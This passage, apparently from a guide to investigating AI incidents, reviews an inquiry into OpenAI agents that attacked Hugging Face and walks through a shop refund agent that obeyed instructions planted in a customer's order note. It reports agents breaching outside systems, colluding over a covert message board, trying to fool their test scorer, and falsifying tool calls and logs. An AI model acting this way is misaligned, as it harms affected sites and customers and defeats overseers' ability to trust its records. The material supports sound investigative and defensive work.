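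Identifying who was responsible took longer than containing the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days from its own systems. Such a record can show what an attacker did, but not who was running it or why. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack, and a full reconstruction needed both sets of records.

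### Six days at OpenAI

METR published its questions for outside investigators on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish the extent and nature of the misbehaviour, then find its causes in training and deployment. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also thought narrower initial inquiries would be useful for giving the public basic facts sooner.

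The inquiry at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days there over three visits. Six of their seven questions resembled METR's own, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

| What METR wanted to know | What the investigation covered |
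|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions? | An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% |
| Which safeguards were active? | Sol's cyber classifiers were off; the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Covered, from transcripts |
| Did separate instances collude? | Covered, from messages and transcripts |
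| Did agents try to deceive people? | Covered, with limited confidence |
| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Which training produced the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the planned remedies address the causes? | Out of scope |

According to METR, investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested *ablation tests*, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

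At OpenAI, the investigators read transcripts that included the models' full reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But they could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not test any explanation by changing the task and watching what the model did. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

The investigators received better data as they asked for more. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, which would have over-represented the attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in these transcripts accounted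 for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts lacked small parts. Any investigator who receives records from an interested party can use the same check.

With more data, the investigators also corrected a basic misreading. They had thought that a label appearing throughout the messages was the name of a project stage. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name one agent had given itself. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

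### What the agents were after

From the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts held that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer.

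OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, as far as the investigators know. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

The evidence for this motive is fairly good but not conclusive. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or records to about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives are often hard to separate. The finding still matters for choosing a remedy, because better protection for answer keys would have done little about agents that already had the answers, whereas removing the impossible tasks or isolating the package store could have prevented much of what followed.

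Investigators also have to check whether a harmful action had an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this *model forensics*. A harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and in most published cases closer study has found a benign reason. The agents at OpenAI might have thought the attack was part of the exercise, but the transcripts are evidence against this, because agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the others did.

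No agent alerted a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no way to do it. That suggests adding a simple tool to any agent system so that agents can report problems to someone who will read the reports. The shop could then test whether its agent uses the tool when it finds, say, another agent's credentials in an order note.

### Transcripts that could lie

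The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. Some made the record show one command while the system ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they evaluated. All were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out a more skilful forgery, which would be harder to notice. Agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, but the investigators saw no case where they succeeded. Agents that edited the logs inside their own containers achieved little, because the authoritative record was elsewhere. This is good evidence for keeping logs on a separate system, but the falsified calls show that separation isn't enough if the agent controls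 what reaches the log.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions and had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available, so the investigators had to work out how to estimate them. The shop can avoid this problem by having the log store timestamp each entry using the store's own clock.

The three investigators had six days and couldn't read all of the more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although the investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, they weren't confident that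 they would have detected it. In future investigations, a model from a different developer could analyse a sample of the same transcripts, and people could study the cases where the two analyses differ.

### The dispute over independence

The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. But OpenAI defined the dates, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these verbatim.

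In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune called for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

The comparison is apt when it comes to scope. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. An airline passenger would certainly ask about the equivalents of both. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return has another reason to be accommodating.

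Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, which a harsh report might do, affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report noted it. They also praised the company for inviting them back and sharing more data.

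Their report deserves considerable trust on the questions it answers, because it includes findings that embarrassed OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail. But it can't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because nobody asked the investigators to examine that. Later work addressed a small part of that question. METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

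*OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent Sam Altman 16 questions, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately on 9 September. A letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), with the same deadline as Blumenthal's, asks whether OpenAI restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and how the company overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

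Less information is public about METR's investigation of Anthropic's test incidents. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no report on those incidents. METR may still have published one, since the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

### Late notice and the duty to report

In the Australian case mentioned earlier, which concerned a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the breach. A delay that long can damage the investigation. If a website's operator deletes its access logs after 60 days, it can no longer establish for itself what an agent read or changed, and has to rely on the developer's account. Anyone whose data the agent reached has also lost nearly three months in which to take precautions.

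The law sets several deadlines, most of which apply to the developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Generally 15 days, less for the gravest harms; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
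| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |

These periods generally start when the organisation learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to detect its agents' attacks can notify a victim months after the attack and still meet the deadline. The definitions also affect what must be reported. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only exposes data might not qualify under that heading. Several of these rules are new, so the shop should check the current text of any that apply to it.

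Data protection law matters most for the refund agent. If the agent shows one customer's address to another, the shop may have to tell the regulator within three days, and must tell the first customer promptly if the risk to her is high. The shop can't meet that deadline if it first has to negotiate with the vendor for the logs. The contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve relevant records as soon as the shop reports an incident, and to tell the shop about any fault in the model that might have affected its customers.

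A quick report will often be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis but didn't specify how to do the analysis. The shop should report what it knows by the deadline, label the rest as unknown and send corrections later.

### From the finding back to the decision

The shop's investigation takes a week. The payment server's log shows that it accepted one approval number for two orders. The transcript contains the customer's note, and a replay on the test copy produces the same request. The accepting authority now needs to know which parts of the risk acceptance have failed.

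The incident refutes the previously supported claim that no over-limit refund goes through without valid approval. The results of the 60 forced calls behind that claim were accurate, but none of the calls used an old approval number, so they now support only the narrower claim that the server blocks requests with no approval at all. The evidence for the monitor is also weaker, because the shop compared each refund with an approval number, and the improper refund looked normal in that comparison. Tests of access to other customers' records can stand because they don't depend on the approval check.

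The investigators then search the server's log for other approvals that the agent used more than once. They find two more, which makes three improper refunds, worth £460 in total, among the 4,000 requests the agent has handled since 1 May. The record of residual risk had "no estimate" for unauthorized refunds in real use. It can now include an observed rate of 0.075%, with an upper 95% limit of about 0.22%. These figures cover only this kind of failure, and other kinds may have escaped notice. The old claim still fails despite the low rate, because the executive had set her limit at zero.

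Until she decides again, the agent can draft refunds but not send them. Clerks use the same payment server, so whoever runs it must also warn the managers responsible for the clerks' refunds. An incident in one agent system often reveals a fault in a safeguard that other systems share, so the risk acceptances for those systems may need review too.

The builders change the server so that each approval works once, for one order and one amount. The red team makes 60 attempts with used approvals, then tries expired ones, altered ones and ones that belong to another customer. The team adds the successful attack to the regression tests. It also has to explain why it missed the fault. It had tested missing approvals, but never genuine ones used where they didn't apply. The same oversight could affect other tests, so the team checks whether an old login session can open a customer's account.

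The executive who accepted the risk in May has an interest in the incident being found minor, because that would make her decision look better. Before she decides what to do with the agent, the privacy officer, or a director who took no part in the original acceptance, should confirm that the investigation is complete and that the summary sent to her matches it. The executive still decides whether to restore the agent's authority, limit it to smaller refunds or retire it, and she signs a new acceptance that cites the incident.

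She may have to decide without knowing why the model followed the instructions in the note. That is tolerable here because the repaired server would block the next attempt. But an agent that had misled customers about their legal rights should stay off that task until investigators understand the cause, unless a person reviews each answer.

Before the restart, testers should reproduce the conditions of the incident and show that the harmful result no longer occurs. For example, agents had used the package store to communicate before OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026, so testers needed to place two agents in separate test environments and check whether one could still leave a message for the other.
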